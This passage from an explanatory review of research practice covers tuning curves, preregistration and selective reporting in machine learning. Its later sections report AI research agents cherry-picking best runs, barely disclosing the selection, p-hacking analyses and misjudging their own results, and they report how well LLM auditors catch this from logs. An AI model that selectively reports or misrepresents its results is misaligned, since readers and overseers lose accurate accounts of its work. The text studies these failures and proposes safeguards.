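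Such a band needs many trials. Only about 7% of single trials score higher than the median best of ten, so a small sample contains few scores that high. Lourie and colleagues found that, at 80% confidence, a researcher needs about 6.25 times as many trials as the largest budget she wants to bound. A search of 48 trials therefore gives a useful upper limit only for budgets of up to about eight trials. That was still enough to show that the language model DeBERTaV3 beat its predecessor. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) extends the bands beyond 48 trials by assuming that scores near the best one follow a particular pattern. But the researchers judged by eye where that pattern began, which is another researcher degree of freedom.

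Confidence bands do not correct for the choice of search space. Lourie and colleagues note that any method seems easy to tune if its search space is small enough. Adam seemed easy to tune in the experiment where Cooper and colleagues gave it a narrow range of good settings.

### Preregistration

Tuning curves use only the trials that a researcher discloses. Preregistration makes it harder to choose which trials to disclose after seeing the results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many choices that a plan can fix in advance. Without a plan, a researcher could switch to a new version of a model after a disappointing start, collect extra samples for some conditions, or test several metrics and report the best. A registered plan doesn't prevent this, but readers could notice it by comparing the paper with the plan.

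This protection is weaker in machine learning than in psychology. A psychologist usually registers her plan before she recruits anyone, so the data don't exist yet. Most benchmarks are public, so a machine-learning researcher could run the whole experiment before registering her plan. The plan is more convincing if the final test uses examples that nobody could have seen when she registered it.

Even an honest plan may cover only one configuration. In the earlier example with three learning rates, method A wins by 1 point if the researcher registers the middle rate, and B wins by 6 if the researcher registers the high rate, even though neither result involves selection after seeing the data. Richman and Wüthrich fixed Muon's learning rate in advance and were then unsure whether that rate explained its poor result.

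A broader claim requires registering more of the study. For a claim about tuned methods, a researcher can register the search, including its ranges, number of trials and selection rule. For a claim about performance across settings, she can register a whole multiverse, as Short and colleagues advise. Readers will then notice if she drops universes that contradict her claim.

Exploratory work is harder to plan, so a dated record may suit it better. In 2018, Sculley and colleagues, whom Dodge and colleagues cite, recommended that researchers keep a time-stamped document of their experimental results throughout a project, as scientists in other fields do.

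### Selective reporting by AI research agents

An AI agent can run far more configurations than a person would, and then write a paper about one of them. Its software could record every run automatically, but the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that typical systems keep no record of the comparisons they discard.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two open-source systems from 2025, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each has a component that judges finished experiments and decides which one to develop or report. The researchers gave this component sets of five experiments whose training, validation and test scores all put them in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. If the component had ignored test scores, its choices would have stayed about the same. Instead, they changed sharply over 200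 trials per condition:

| System | Chose the best on validation: original, reversed | Chose the worst on validation: original, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5%, 43.5% | 1%, 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0%, 31.5% | 0%, 49% |

This selection required no intent to deceive, because the software gave the component access to the test scores. Developers could prevent it by hiding those scores until after the selection.

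Agents sometimes select results even when their transcripts show that they are aware of the practice. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes Owen's case study InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each data set. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

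Other agents have behaved better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read the raw model calls and all the submitted code from two case studies and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the 11 people surveyed had expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. Two case studies are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that it isn't inevitable.

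Openly reporting the best attempt can mislead too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a prediction program using data from 2006. The best of three attempts beat a single attempt by 0.0081 on held-out data from 2006, but by only 0.0022 on data from 2007. The agents' average improvement over the original program also shrank, from 0.0280 to 0.0092, so the problem went beyond picking the best attempt, and much of the improvement was specific to 2006.

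Agents may also misjudge their results during the work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of 310 experiments in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that the agents took for improvements, only 16% beat the best earlier result in the run, but the agents based later experiments on 91%. In 150 chip-design experiments, 29% of the supposed improvements were real, as were 20% of the results that the agents judged not to be improvements.

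### Whether complete logs expose selection

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* also measured how much logs and code help an auditor. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for selective reporting in 200 AI-run projects, half of which contained it. With only the finished paper, it was right 53.5% of the time, little better than guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 70% of the time. The share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%, and the share of clean projects it wrongly flagged rose from 25% to 27%.

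Those error rates are too high for an automatic verdict. If one project in ten contained selective reporting, nearly four in five of the flagged projects would contain none. A newer auditor might do better, but no auditor can reliably find discarded runs from a paper that doesn't mention them. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper.

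A complete log of one project may not show that the project was chosen from several. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data and question. An independent AI review of methods passed 86% of their reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore run 20 agents, keep the report that best supported it and publish that report with its full, genuine log. The paper's proposed remedy, Agentic Bootstrap, uses agents to sample many plausible analyses and logs all of them, much like a multiverse analysis whose options come from AI.

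*Inference after coding agents* (2026) offers a statistical correction for p-hacking by AI agents. Leading agents refused to select favourable results in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another, so good behaviour in one test doesn't guarantee it in the next. The method replays the agent on many subsamples of the data, estimates how readily it picks an analysis because the result looks good, and corrects the statistics accordingly. In Gelman and Loken's terms, it measures how *φ(y)*, the choice of analysis, changes with the data. Nobody can do this with a human researcher, who would remember the first attempt. The replay covers only the agent's own choices, so a person who ran 20 agents and reported one would still have to disclose the rest.
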